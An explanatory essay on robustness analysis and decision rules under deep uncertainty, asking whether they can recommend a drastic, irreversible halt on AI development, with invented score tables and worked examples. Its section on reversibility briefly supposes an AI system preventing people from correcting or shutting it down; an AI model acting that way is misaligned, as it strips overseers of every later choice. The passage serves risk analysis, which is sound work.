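# Whether robustness analysis can recommend decisive, irreversible action on AI

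## What robustness analysis is, and the charge that it cannot be decisive

Robustness analysis is a family of methods for choosing a course of action when the future is too uncertain to forecast. Analysts test each option against many scenarios and look for one that turns out acceptably in most of them, even if another option would do better in the scenario that seems most likely. Planners have applied these methods to water supply, energy, transport and climate policy. The methods also seem suited to artificial intelligence (AI), but critics often charge that they can recommend only mild, reversible measures, while AI may call for something harsher, such as a binding international halt.

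Some people want decisive action because they think measures taken after an AI system first escaped human control would come too late. Others fear such action because it could give up large medical and economic gains, and hand governments sweeping powers, to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

### Deep uncertainty

The methods, many of which were first developed at the American research institute RAND, are meant for deep uncertainty. RAND's summary *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or disagree about, how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how much the outcomes are worth. In AI policy, specialists disagree about all three: whether more capable systems will resist correction, how probable a catastrophe is and how soon it could come, and how much lost medical progress a given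 cut in that probability would be worth.

Marchau et al. (2019), in the introduction to a handbook of these methods, treat deep uncertainty as the highest of four levels of uncertainty. At the first level, the past is a good enough guide to the future. At the second, probabilities describe the situation well, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At the third, planners can list a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, and the sensible response is a precaution like leaving an umbrella in the car. At the fourth, either there are many plausible futures and many rival models of the system, or planners know only that they do not know.

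A plan fitted to a single forecast can fail badly if the forecast is wrong. The usual remedy is to assign probabilities to different outcomes and choose the option with the best probability-weighted average result. If the evidence does not settle the probabilities, the philosopher John Broome advises using one's best guess. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical paper on robustness as a decision rule, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe the worry that the optimal policy on that guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities the evidence does not exclude.

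Suppose, for illustration, that halting AI development causes a loss of 10 units whatever happens, and prevents a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100. If the catastrophe has a probability of 5%, carrying on has an expected loss of 5, so the halt is a mistake. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, so the halt is worthwhile. The threshold is 10%. If some reasonable people estimate 5% and others 20%, and no evidence can move either side, the recommendation depends entirely on which estimate is used. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can, in such conditions, undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

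Robustness analysis is not always the right tool. Its developers accept that maximising expected value is appropriate when uncertainties are shallow. Robustness analysis also takes time and money, and Marchau et al. expect it to be worth it when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the range of possible policies is wide. The last condition matters for AI because the analysis can improve little if the only options are a total halt and business as usual.

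### How robust decision making works

The best-known method of this kind is robust decision making (RDM), which grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falklands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight rather than predictions. In RDM, analysts seek that kind of insight by running an imperfect model thousands of times to learn which assumptions make a plan fail.

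Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the procedure with an early study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise cleaner technology.

The parties first frame the problem by writing down their goals and how to measure them, the actions open to them, what they do not know or control, and how the actions connect to results. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone, a subsidy alone, and the two together. Their model simulated many energy users with different preferences, whose choices affect the wider economy.

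The analysts then simulated many futures. Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but for others the literature gave only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. In each scenario, the analysts measured a strategy by its regret, the gap between its result and the best result any of the strategies achieved in that scenario.

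Analysts then search the results for a short description of the conditions under which a strategy fails, one that covers most of the bad runs. Robalino and Lempert narrowed the uncertainties to the five that mattered most for the decision. They found that adding a subsidy to the tax could do better than the tax alone if energy users had differing preferences and either clean technologies became cheaper as more people bought them or users learned about a technology by adopting it.

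The analysts then revise the strategy to remove the weakness and test it again. Often the revision is a plan that changes course when agreed warning signs appear. They also search the futures they had set aside for cases that would overturn the finding. In the carbon study, they found none.

At the end of the analysis, decision-makers receive a picture of the trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert mapped which strategy performed best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combination did best where both probabilities were moderate or high. A minister who thought both were very low could reasonably use the same map to choose the tax alone.

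Lempert and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, describe RDM as a loop: propose a strategy, find the clusters of futures to which it is vulnerable, and weigh the trade-offs in hedging against them. They state that "RDM does not determine the best strategy." The charge of timidity still applies, however, because researchers in the field, as Mogensen and Thorstad observe, favour strategies that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. A bias against drastic action could enter through that standard, through the choice of scenarios, or through the list of options. We cannot yet tell from experience whether it does because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the tools are recent and the decisions they inform play out over decades.

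### Drastic moves and irreversible moves

Mildness and reversibility are separate properties, although they are paired in the charge's phrase "mild, reversible measures." A move is drastic rather than mild if it imposes large burdens or restrictions at once. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a move counts as irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be so difficult or expensive that later decision-makers have in effect lost the choice.

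AI policy supplies examples of every combination:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | A rule that developers must report large training runs to a regulator | Publishing the trained parameters of a powerful model for anyone to download |
| **Drastic** | A one-year suspension of all large training runs that lapses unless governments renew it | Destroying the world's advanced AI chips and the factories that make them |

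The reporting rule costs little, and a legislature can repeal it. The suspension would immediately idle data centres and cut off revenue, but developers could resume when it lapsed, with some loss of staff and momentum. Rebuilding the chip factories would take many years, and the industry would have to recover the skills it had lost. Publishing the model is cheap and restricts nobody, but no government can recall the files once strangers have copied them. A mild action is therefore not always a cautious one, and a planner who worries about irreversibility should worry more about publishing the model than about the suspension.

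### No-regret moves, options and big bets

*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie 1997), an article by three McKinsey consultants, sorts business moves by how they pay off across scenarios. No-regret moves pay off in every scenario. Options bring a large gain in some scenarios and a small loss in the others, usually because the company starts with a modest investment, such as a pilot trial before a product launch, and can expand or withdraw later. Big bets are large commitments that bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others.

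Courtney and colleagues note that no-regret moves can be as large as building new capacity or entering a market, even when uncertainty is high, though managers tend to think of them as obvious steps like cutting costs or studying competitors. Some big bets can also be reversed. Microsoft staked money and reputation on a closed online network in the 1990s, then rebuilt the service around the internet when open networks won. It could change course because it watched the market closely, accepted its losses and employed engineers with general skills.

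Hedging a big bet has drawbacks. Federal Express bought and refitted its own aircraft when it launched overnight delivery, and came close to bankruptcy in its first two years. Leasing standard cargo planes would have limited the money at risk, but it would also have brought the company under restrictive aviation rules. Contracting out local collection would have weakened the door-to-door service customers were paying for. A halt on AI development raises the same problem, since exemptions that make it less burdensome may also let through the development it is meant to stop.

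When these terms are applied to public policy, the name "no-regret" is misleading. A move that gains a little in every scenario can still leave a great deal of regret, in the technical sense, if a bolder move would have averted a disaster in one of them. The threefold scheme also has no obvious place for a move that requires a large sacrifice from the start, is tolerable in the scenarios where it proves unnecessary, and is very valuable in the rest. The initial sacrifice is too large for an option, and the possible losses are not severe enough for a big bet. The dispute is about whether any drastic measure on AI is a move of this kind.

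### Three forms of the charge

One version of the charge is that the test itself rewards keeping options open, and at least one measure does. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed it in 1972. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, the measure scores a first move by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves attainable. Suppose there are ten such plans. A permanent ban on large training runs that leaves three attainable scores 0.3, and a reporting rule that leaves nine scores 0.9. The scores would be the same even if the three were far better than the other six.

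The complaint is fair against that measure, although the measure penalises lost choice rather than drastic action. A drastic step such as a one-year suspension might leave all ten plans attainable. RDM's usual standard compares results instead of counting open options, so extending the complaint to it would require further argument about the formal tests. Business writers on options do not treat flexibility as an end in itself either. Courtney (1999), in *Keeping Your Options Open*, tells companies to choose between an option and a full commitment by the value each delivers.

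A different argument, that only mild measures can do acceptably well in every scenario, is incomplete as it stands. The reasoning is that a drastic move has drawbacks in every scenario, including those in which AI turns out harmless, so with enough scenarios it will look wasteful in some, while a reporting rule will never look very bad. But the reporting rule has to be tested against the same scenarios, and in some of them it fails to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion follows only if we also assume either that a move must never do worse than carrying on as now, which is the no-regret standard and much stricter than robustness, or that the set of scenarios leaves out the dangerous ones.

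Analysts do leave out dangerous scenarios. Marchau et al. cite research showing that scenario writers have rarely dealt with sharp breaks and tend to stay close to business as usual. Where outcomes lie along a range, Courtney and colleagues even recommend using at most four or five scenarios, which should cover the probable range but not necessarily everything possible. That may be sound advice for a firm entering the Indian market, but for AI it could remove the futures in which a halt would help, leaving a halt with drawbacks in every scenario and benefits in none. Even a halt that governments could lift the next day would then fail a robustness test, just as a permanent one would.

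The remaining form of the charge, that robustness analysis always advises waiting for more information, misdescribes what the field teaches. The charge assumes that research is the cure for ignorance, so every analysis will end with a call for another. But Marchau et al. define the field's problems as ones where gathering information cannot reduce the uncertainty enough. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, wants decision-makers to manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it. Economists do have a respectable reason for some delay, which is the quasi-option value of keeping a choice open until one learns more.

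The charge still has some force in practice, because the advice in the same literature is to monitor events and adapt, and an official who would prefer not to act can monitor indefinitely. Courtney and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies, where managers who distrust their instincts put off big decisions and busy themselves with quality programmes and cost-cutting. They warn that waiting gives competitors an opening. Courtney (2001) even suggests that a company that tries to shape its market may earn more, at lower risk, under extreme uncertainty than in calmer times. That claim is about firms seeking profit, and it does not transfer directly to governments considering a ban. The warning about delay transfers better, because while governments wait, developers train stronger systems and more companies come to depend on them, which changes the options governments will have next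 year. An analyst who leaves that change out of the model makes waiting look harmless and will tend to recommend it.

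## How the test of robustness decides whether a drastic move can win

We can calculate whether the formal tests favour mild measures. Each test ranks options using a table of scores, so we can put a drastic option in the table and see where it ranks.

The table has a row for each option and a column for each scenario. Each cell holds f(x, s), the score of option x in scenario s, with higher scores better. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares such tests in water planning and traces their differences to a few choices: whether to use the raw score, the regret or a pass or fail; which scenarios to count; and how to combine the results into one number.

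### Four tests

Dominance is the least controversial comparison. Option x weakly dominates option y if

f(x, s) ≥ f(y, s) in every scenario s, and f(x, s) > f(y, s) in at least one.

If option x does at least as well as a rival in every case, we can choose x over that rival without probabilities, because we don't need to know which case is real. The no-regret standard applies this test by comparing an option with carrying on as now.

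Maximin ranks options by their worst score:

W(x) = the minimum of f(x, s) over all s; choose the option with the highest W.

The mathematician Abraham Wald adapted the maximin rule from John von Neumann's theory of games. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, an online essay, explains that the decision-maker plays safe by treating nature as an opponent that responds to each choice with the worst scenario for that choice.

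Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, first converts each score into a regret:

r(x, s) = the maximum of f(y, s) over all options y, minus f(x, s); choose the option whose largest r is lowest.

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact, and add that RAND's analysts use it a lot.

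Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a result that is good enough. With a threshold t for "good enough",

N(x) = the number of scenarios in which f(x, s) ≥ t; choose the option with the highest N.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between keeping its current policy, a no-regret package (say, safety research, incident reporting and better security at AI companies) and a halt agreement. A score of 0 means catastrophe, and the scale has no upper limit. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the tests work.

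| Invented scores | Slow progress | Fast progress, control solved | Fast progress, control unsolved | Fast progress, control unsolved, rival evades any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carrying on** | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **No-regret package** | 82 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| **Halt agreement** | 60 | 55 | 70 | 15 |

The package weakly dominates carrying on, since it scores higher in three scenarios and the same in the fourth. On these numbers, the government has no reason to carry on as now. But the package comes close to catastrophe in both scenarios where control is unsolved. The halt dominates neither of the other options, since it scores below both in the first two columns.

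To find the regrets, take the best score in each column (82, 100, 70 and 15) and subtract. Carrying on has regrets of 2, 0, 70 and 15, the package 0, 0, 60 and 7, and the halt 22, 45, 0 and 0. The tests then give these results:

| | Carrying on | No-regret package | Halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst score (maximin: highest wins)** | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| **Largest regret (lowest wins)** | 70 | 60 | 45 |
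| **Scenarios scoring at least 50** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Scenarios scoring at least 75** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average, all scenarios weighted equally** | 45 | 50 | 50 |

A no-regret move and a robust move can therefore differ. The package is called no-regret because it is compared with carrying on, which does even worse in the dangerous scenarios. Compared with the halt, it has a regret of 60. A drastic move can win without dominating the alternatives. The halt causes losses in half the scenarios, but it still wins under both Wald's test and Savage's because its rivals lose more in the other half.

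Whether the halt wins the satisficing test depends on the threshold. It wins at any threshold above 8 and up to 55, ties with the package above 55 and up to 60, and loses at anything higher. An official who regards today's prosperity as the minimum acceptable will set a high threshold and find that no drastic measure passes. McPhail and colleagues class this test as more risk-averse at higher thresholds, but in the worked table a high threshold has the opposite effect. A threshold of 75 favours the options that do very well in two scenarios and disastrously in the other two, because a pass-or-fail count ignores how far an option falls short.

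McPhail and colleagues point out that if one option did better than another in every scenario, the choice of test would not affect their order. The package and the halt each come first in two columns, so here the choice matters a great deal. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which used five such measures to design a European energy policy, advises analysts to use several. That is sensible here too, but a government that ran every test in the table would still have to decide how much prosperity to give up to avoid a near-catastrophe.

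### The objection from probability

Maximin recommends the halt because it scores 15 against 8 in the scenario where a rival evades the agreement, and would do so even if that scenario had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Minimax regret is less prone to this problem because a scenario in which every option does badly produces little regret, but it also ignores how likely each scenario is.

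If the first two scenarios each have a probability of 40% and the last two 10% each, the package has an expected score of 74.6 and the halt 54.5. Anyone with good evidence for those probabilities should reject the halt, regardless of the results of Wald's and Savage's tests. Defenders of the tests reply that nobody has such evidence under deep uncertainty. But that doesn't show that these particular tests are the right substitute. Rival tests have existed for a long time, and Milnor (1951) studied the various criteria by their underlying axioms in *Games Against Nature*.

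Mogensen and Thorstad examine this question for robust satisficing, the rule of choosing the option that gives acceptable results across the widest range of possibilities. They trace its appeal to the worry about relying on a best guess. Philosophers sometimes picture the sets of probabilities that the evidence allows as a committee in which each member holds one set. Acting on a best guess lets one member decide for all, and so do some of the rules philosophers have devised for this situation. One rule permits any option that is best on at least one member's probabilities. Another judges each option by its lowest expected value, so the most pessimistic member decides.

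This complaint makes sense only if more of the committee can be said to be on one side than on the other. The committee may be infinite, so "more" requires a way to measure the size of each side. But a measure over sets of probabilities looks very much like a probability of probabilities, and Savage argued that anyone who has one can average over it to get a single probability for each event. The method would then depend on single probabilities, which its users say they lack.

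Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. A measure counts as a probability only if exactly one member of the committee is right. On the philosopher James Joyce's view, vague evidence calls for equally vague opinions, so no single member is right and the measure is only a way of weighing opinions. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many readers this will persuade, and they note that writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists.

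The way out is unavailable in any case when analysts count scenarios, as they usually do, because exactly one scenario will come true. The halt reaches 50 in three of the four scenarios, and that fraction is also its probability of reaching 50 if each scenario has a probability of 25%. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the charge of smuggling in probabilities is "harder to evade" here, and they seem right. A count of scenarios means little unless someone can defend treating them equally, and splitting one scenario into two would change the count. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because splitting a scenario leaves the worst case unchanged, but they do so only by ignoring probability altogether.

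### Good enough, or best?

A separate question is why robust satisficing should count acceptable results instead of best ones. In the 1960s the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule that counts best results. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the scenarios and picks the option with the highest expected score under the largest share of those assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's rule to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter backs every acceptable candidate.

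The two rules give different results for the worked table. The package is best on about 53% of the possible probability assignments and the halt on about 47%, so Starr's rule picks the package. If "acceptable" means an expected score of at least 50, the halt is acceptable on about 57% of those assignments and the package on about 50%, so robust satisficing picks the halt.

Under plurality voting, adding an option similar to the leading one can split its support and change the winner, as Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate with climate policy. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the mixture wins. If a second mixture with a larger subsidy is added, the 60% may divide evenly between the two mixtures, and the tax wins with 40%. Similarly, listing the AI package in two slightly different versions could make the halt win under Starr's rule.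 Approval voting avoids this, provided that what counts as acceptable does not depend on which other options are available.

Regret fails that condition. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option to the worked table, a state-funded race to build the most capable AI, with scores of 80, 120, 0 and 0. The best score in the second scenario rises from 100 to 120, so the halt's largest regret rises from 45 to 65, while the package's stays at 60. The package now wins under Savage's test, although the race has a largest regret of 70 and nobody would choose it. Adding a plan that prepares a halt without yet imposing one could change the ranking again.

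Removing an option can have an even larger effect. If an analyst leaves the halt off the list, the mild package scores best in every scenario, so it has no regret and appears impossible to improve on. A bias against drastic action can therefore come from the list of options rather than from the test.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed threshold over regret, contrary to the usual practice in RDM. They also argue that regret is a poor guide to catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, yet no option would carry any regret. The worked table includes a milder case, in which a rival evades the agreement and the halt has zero regret but scores only 15. RDM's developers defend regret by saying that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives.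 That is a real concern for a minister, but it is about blame and should count for less when the possible loss is very large.

The result still depends on where a fixed threshold is set. With a threshold of 5, the package and the halt both pass in all four scenarios. With a threshold of 12, the halt still passes in all four, but the package passes in only two. People who disagree about whether scores of 8 and 10 count as catastrophes will therefore disagree about the halt. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may not be the best voting rule. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to their case, since some other rules involve no threshold.

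### The tests as rules of thumb

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a related philosophical paper, explains why institutions might not simply estimate probabilities and maximise expected value. It separates what makes an action right from what makes a good procedure for choosing one. People who help their families out of love may do more good than people who calculate the benefits of each kindness. Similarly, an institution may come closer to the highest expected value by stress-testing its plans than by trying to compute that value. Under deep uncertainty, a full probabilistic model takes substantial resources to build, and it may fit sparse data too closely or reproduce the forecasters' biases.

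The saving in cost matters little for a decision as large as a halt, since governments could afford almost any amount of modelling. The unreliability of the models is a better argument, because spending more does not supply missing data. But if the tests are rules of thumb, the reason to trust them is how well they work, and no one has seen that on a decision like this. A government would be unwise to adopt or reject a halt on the result of a single test.

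Critics also object that the field has only given new names to old rules such as maximin. The heuristics paper accepts that the rules for the final choice are familiar, but says the novelty is in the earlier steps of building a model, searching for options and deciding when to stop.

### Who fills in the table

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls that earlier work structuring. He observes that decision theory usually starts with a finished table of options, scenarios and results, and explains little about how the table was made. He suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in making the table.

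The theory requires that the scenarios not depend on which option the government chooses, a condition that is easy to break in AI policy. The scenario "Control unsolved" may violate it, because a halt could give researchers time to solve the problem or could drive development into secret laboratories where nobody works on it. Analysts can fix this by defining the scenario by a fact that no policy changes, such as how hard the control problem is, and including the effect of extra time in the scores. Without this fix, even dominance can mislead, because an option that scores better in every scenario may also make the worst scenarios more likely.

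Applied analysts often define their scenarios around an existing policy. Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply in which analysts set a target, that the reservoirs should fully meet demand with 95% reliability, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the present system to miss it. This gave them two scenarios, in effect "too dry" and "wet enough", without forecasting the climate in detail. But the line between the scenarios marks where the present system fails, and a different system might fail under different conditions.

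A Californian study by Groves and Lempert (2007) did the same on a larger scale, with 16 uncertain inputs and 24 strategies for supplying water. They took one strategy as the base case and counted it as failing wherever its regret exceeded a set amount. They described the failures with two scenarios, which used only three of the 16 inputs and covered 75% of the failures. But the base case did well enough in nearly two-fifths of the simulated futures inside those scenarios. Because failure was defined by regret, adding or removing a strategy could have changed the boundaries of the scenarios as well as the ranking.

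In the AI example, carrying on scores 0 in both scenarios where control is unsolved, so an analyst who started from carrying on would have no reason to separate them. But the halt scores 70 if rivals comply and 15 if they cheat. If the two scenarios were merged, the halt would look excellent to a reader who assumed compliance and nearly useless to one who assumed cheating, and the table would not show why they disagreed.

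Helgeson responds to the charge of favouritism by saying that analysts can repeat the exercise with a different option as the base case each time. He also quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron on why the search for new options matters: "I cannot choose it if I do not think of it." Analysts who start with the option of carrying on and repair its failures one at a time are likely to arrive at something like the no-regret package. To find out whether a halt does better, they have to include it among the options and work out where it fails too.

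## Irreversibility on both sides of the choice

A table of scores represents a decision as one that governments make once, but in practice they can often wait, learn something and choose later. Both sides in the dispute over AI appeal to that possibility. Opponents of a halt want governments to wait before imposing one, and supporters want developers to wait before building more capable systems.

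### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions to develop land that nobody could later restore. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year. If the owner will know more by then about what the forest is worth, waiting has quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

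In an invented example, a government must decide whether a company may build a very capable AI system now or has to wait. Building now brings an immediate benefit of 10. The system later brings a further 50 with probability 0.8 or a loss of 200 with probability 0.2, so the expected result is 10 + 40 − 40 = 10. Waiting brings nothing at first, but researchers then find out which case holds. The company builds only in the good case, so the expected result of waiting is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

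If researchers were going to learn nothing, waiting would be worth 0, because building later would have an expected value of 40 − 40 = 0 and not building would also bring 0. Building now, which is worth 10, would then be the better choice. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting to 40, which makes waiting better than building now. This increase of 40 is the quasi-option value.

However, the wait may become permanent. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth 40(1 − q), and building now is better once q exceeds 0.75. A rival may also build the system during the wait, before anyone has learned whether it is safe. That outcome has an expected value of 0, the same as a permanent halt, so if its probability is r, waiting is worth 40(1 − q − r). If each outcome had a 40% chance, building now would be better.

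Tests that ignore probability give different answers. If the only danger of waiting is that the halt becomes permanent, waiting never scores below 0, while building now can score −190. The largest regret from waiting is 60, which occurs if the system would have worked well and the halt never ends. The largest regret from building now is 190. Maximin and minimax regret therefore both recommend waiting even if the halt is certain to be permanent, which is the opposite of the bias that critics allege. If we add a scenario in which a rival builds during the wait and the system goes badly, the worst score for waiting falls to −200. Maximin then recommends building now, because the initial 10 makes its worst score −190. Minimax regret still recommends waiting.

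The example also assumes that knowledge arrives with time. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed the owner learns about the land whether or not anyone develops it. That is only partly true of AI, since researchers learn a good deal about a system by building it. If waiting has only a one-in-four chance of producing the answer, it is worth 40 × 0.25 = 10, no more than building now. A halt that also stops safety research would lose most of its quasi-option value.

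### Why learning does not always favour caution

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the idea that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to take irreversible steps now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves this for an all-or-nothing commitment. If waiting is best when little information is expected, it is also best when more is expected. The effect also holds for a planner who can turn farmland into highways in either of two periods but can never turn it back. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave in the first period.

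Epstein also found the condition that decides other cases. Let a be the first decision, b the later one, x the true state of the world, and p the beliefs held when choosing b. The best result a person can then expect is

j(a, p) = the maximum over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b),

where U is the person's utility. Better information pushes beliefs towards the extremes. In the AI example, a 20% belief in the bad case becomes either 0% or 100%. What matters is how this spreading of beliefs changes the benefit of a slightly larger a. If that benefit (the derivative of j with respect to a) is a convex function of p, the spreading raises its average, so better information favours a larger first step. If it is concave, better information favours a smaller one. If it is neither, the answer can go either way, depending on what people believe and what they expect to learn.

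Such ambiguous cases are common. Spending savings is irreversible, but Epstein showed that the prospect of learning sooner does not always lead people to spend less at first. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) trace much of the irreversibility effect to economists' practice of modeling irreversibility as an infinite cost of going back. When they used a smoothly rising cost in the forest problem, the direction of the effect depended on how the curvature of that cost changes, which nobody could measure for an AI treaty. In their version of an investment problem, where the cost of switching depends only on how much the investor switches, the prospect of learning made no difference.

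Salanié and Treich's explanation runs against the usual advice to stay flexible. People who will be well informed later will make fewer mistakes, so they can more safely take a first step that makes later mistakes more harmful. By this reasoning, a government that expects reliable safety tests might accept faster development until the tests become possible.

Attitude to risk matters too. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose use may cause damage later. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence, the strength of a person's urge to save against future risk, is more than twice the person's aversion to risk. In a standard family of utility functions, this requires relative risk aversion below 1, so the condition fails for the most risk-averse people. Because better science will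 reduce the risk they face later, they need a smaller safety margin today.

*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* presents analytical and numerical results suggesting that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. How widely it holds matters most for steps that are difficult but possible to reverse, which include most halts. For a step that removes the later choice altogether, such as creating a system that nobody can switch off, Epstein's all-or-nothing result applies and the case for waiting is much stronger.

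### Sunk costs against lasting damage

A power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions cannot get the money back if the pollution later turns out to be harmless. Environmental policy therefore has irreversible costs as well as irreversible benefits. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the investment proves a waste. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning lowers today's emissions if the policy has no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

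Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how long a government should wait when both kinds of irreversibility are present. In Pindyck's model, the harm from each ton of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and the government chooses when to end emissions for good at a cost it can never recover. Pindyck showed that the government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary cost-benefit threshold, the level at which benefits equal costs. Here γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes more volatile. With an interest rate of 4% and a harm that has no trend but an annual volatility of 20%, γ equals 2, so the harm must reach twice the ordinary threshold.

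Uncertainty delays action in the model even if the pollution never decays. In one of Pindyck's numerical examples with permanent pollution, making the random fluctuations four times larger raises the amount of pollution that justifies action from 6.74 to 16.21 million tons. This happens because acting commits the government to the whole future path of cuts, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. The economist Charles Sims writes that this economic irreversibility, which includes political inflexibility as well as sunk costs, often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of the damage.

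The model would count against an early halt if applied directly to AI. But the asymmetry depends on harm that builds up gradually, so it may fit the loss of jobs to AI but not a single training run that produces an uncontrollable system, where all the damage could occur in the last month of waiting. Pindyck also assumes that all the costs of the policy are sunk, and concedes that this may be extreme. The sunk cost of a one-year suspension of training is about one year's lost progress. Pindyck reports that Kolstad found temporary emission cuts to be better than permanent ones, and the same reasoning supports a suspension over a ban.

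### Counting the end states left open

Rosenhead and his colleagues measured flexibility more directly, by the share of acceptable end states that can still be reached after a first step. Their method is also called robustness analysis, although it is only one method in the family. Since the set of acceptable end states is the same for every first step, a drastic step scores worse than inaction only if it rules out more of them.

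The table below applies the measure to AI, with invented judgements about four end states that a government might accept.

| Acceptable end state | Carrying on | Two-year suspension | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many companies sell advanced AI that people can control** | Open | Open | Closed |
| **One international project runs the most capable systems** | Closed | Open | Closed |
| **Advanced AI arrives only after decades of safety research** | Closed | Open | Closed |
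| **Governments keep AI near today's level for good** | Closed | Open | Open |
| **Score** | 1/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 |

These judgements assume that if governments carry on as now, competing companies will soon become too powerful to accept an international project and progress will soon outrun safety research. On that assumption, the drastic but temporary suspension scores best. Someone who thinks that carrying on closes off no options would score it 4/4, the same as the suspension. The permanent ban would then look far worse than carrying on, because it closes off more options.

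*Robustness Analysis*, a summary from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing (IfM), notes that analysts can also use the measure with several futures. Suppose that in one future nobody ever learns to control advanced AI, so only the last end state is acceptable. Carrying on scores 0, while the suspension and the permanent ban both score 1. So even an irreversible step can score 1 if it rules out only unacceptable end states.

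The measure treats an end state as either open or closed, so an international project that would cost ten times as much after another five years of competition still counts as open. This is a weakness because the estimates that matter most for AI are of how expensive or how likely a reversal would be.

### How reversible AI development is

Loss of control is the clearest case of irreversibility. If an AI system can prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down, they lose all their later choices. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that deploying a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone. But survivors would not necessarily regain the power to decide what happened next.

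Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is irreversible in a narrower sense. A later halt on large training runs would not stop people from modifying a model they already have. If the model can do little harm, or if defences improve faster than people find new uses for it, the release may have only temporary effects. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the release may permanently change what governments have to defend against.

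A race between developers is reversible in principle, but stopping gets harder as investors commit more money and armed forces come to rely on the products. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is ahead by a small number of months. A company that stops alone will soon fall behind, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down. An agreement could remove that reason, so a government deciding whether to wait has to judge whether an agreement will be harder to reach next year.

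### How reversible a halt is

Supporters of a halt often call it the reversible choice because governments can always resume development later. Bostrom lists several ways this could prove false. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. Governments might procrastinate each time a date for resuming approached, as a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may keep putting it off. Even without procrastination, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades, and development would never resume.

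Enforcing a halt could also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to police it could push the world toward totalitarianism. A halt that exempted national security could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight. These political effects could outlast the halt, because a government that lifted it would not automatically give up the powers it had gained.

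If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt on AI development, the halt becomes more dangerous to end the longer it lasts. Developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once when it ends, so progress could be faster and riskier than if it had been steady throughout, and society would have had no practice in living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the halt lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody can enforce any rule. The growing danger of ending the halt gives governments another reason not to end it.

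Bostrom compares pauses by how they come about. A pause is most reversible when the leading company uses up its head start on extra safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, since tight global enforcement leaves no country where development could continue. Looser enforcement would leave room for secret programmes and for states that refuse to join.

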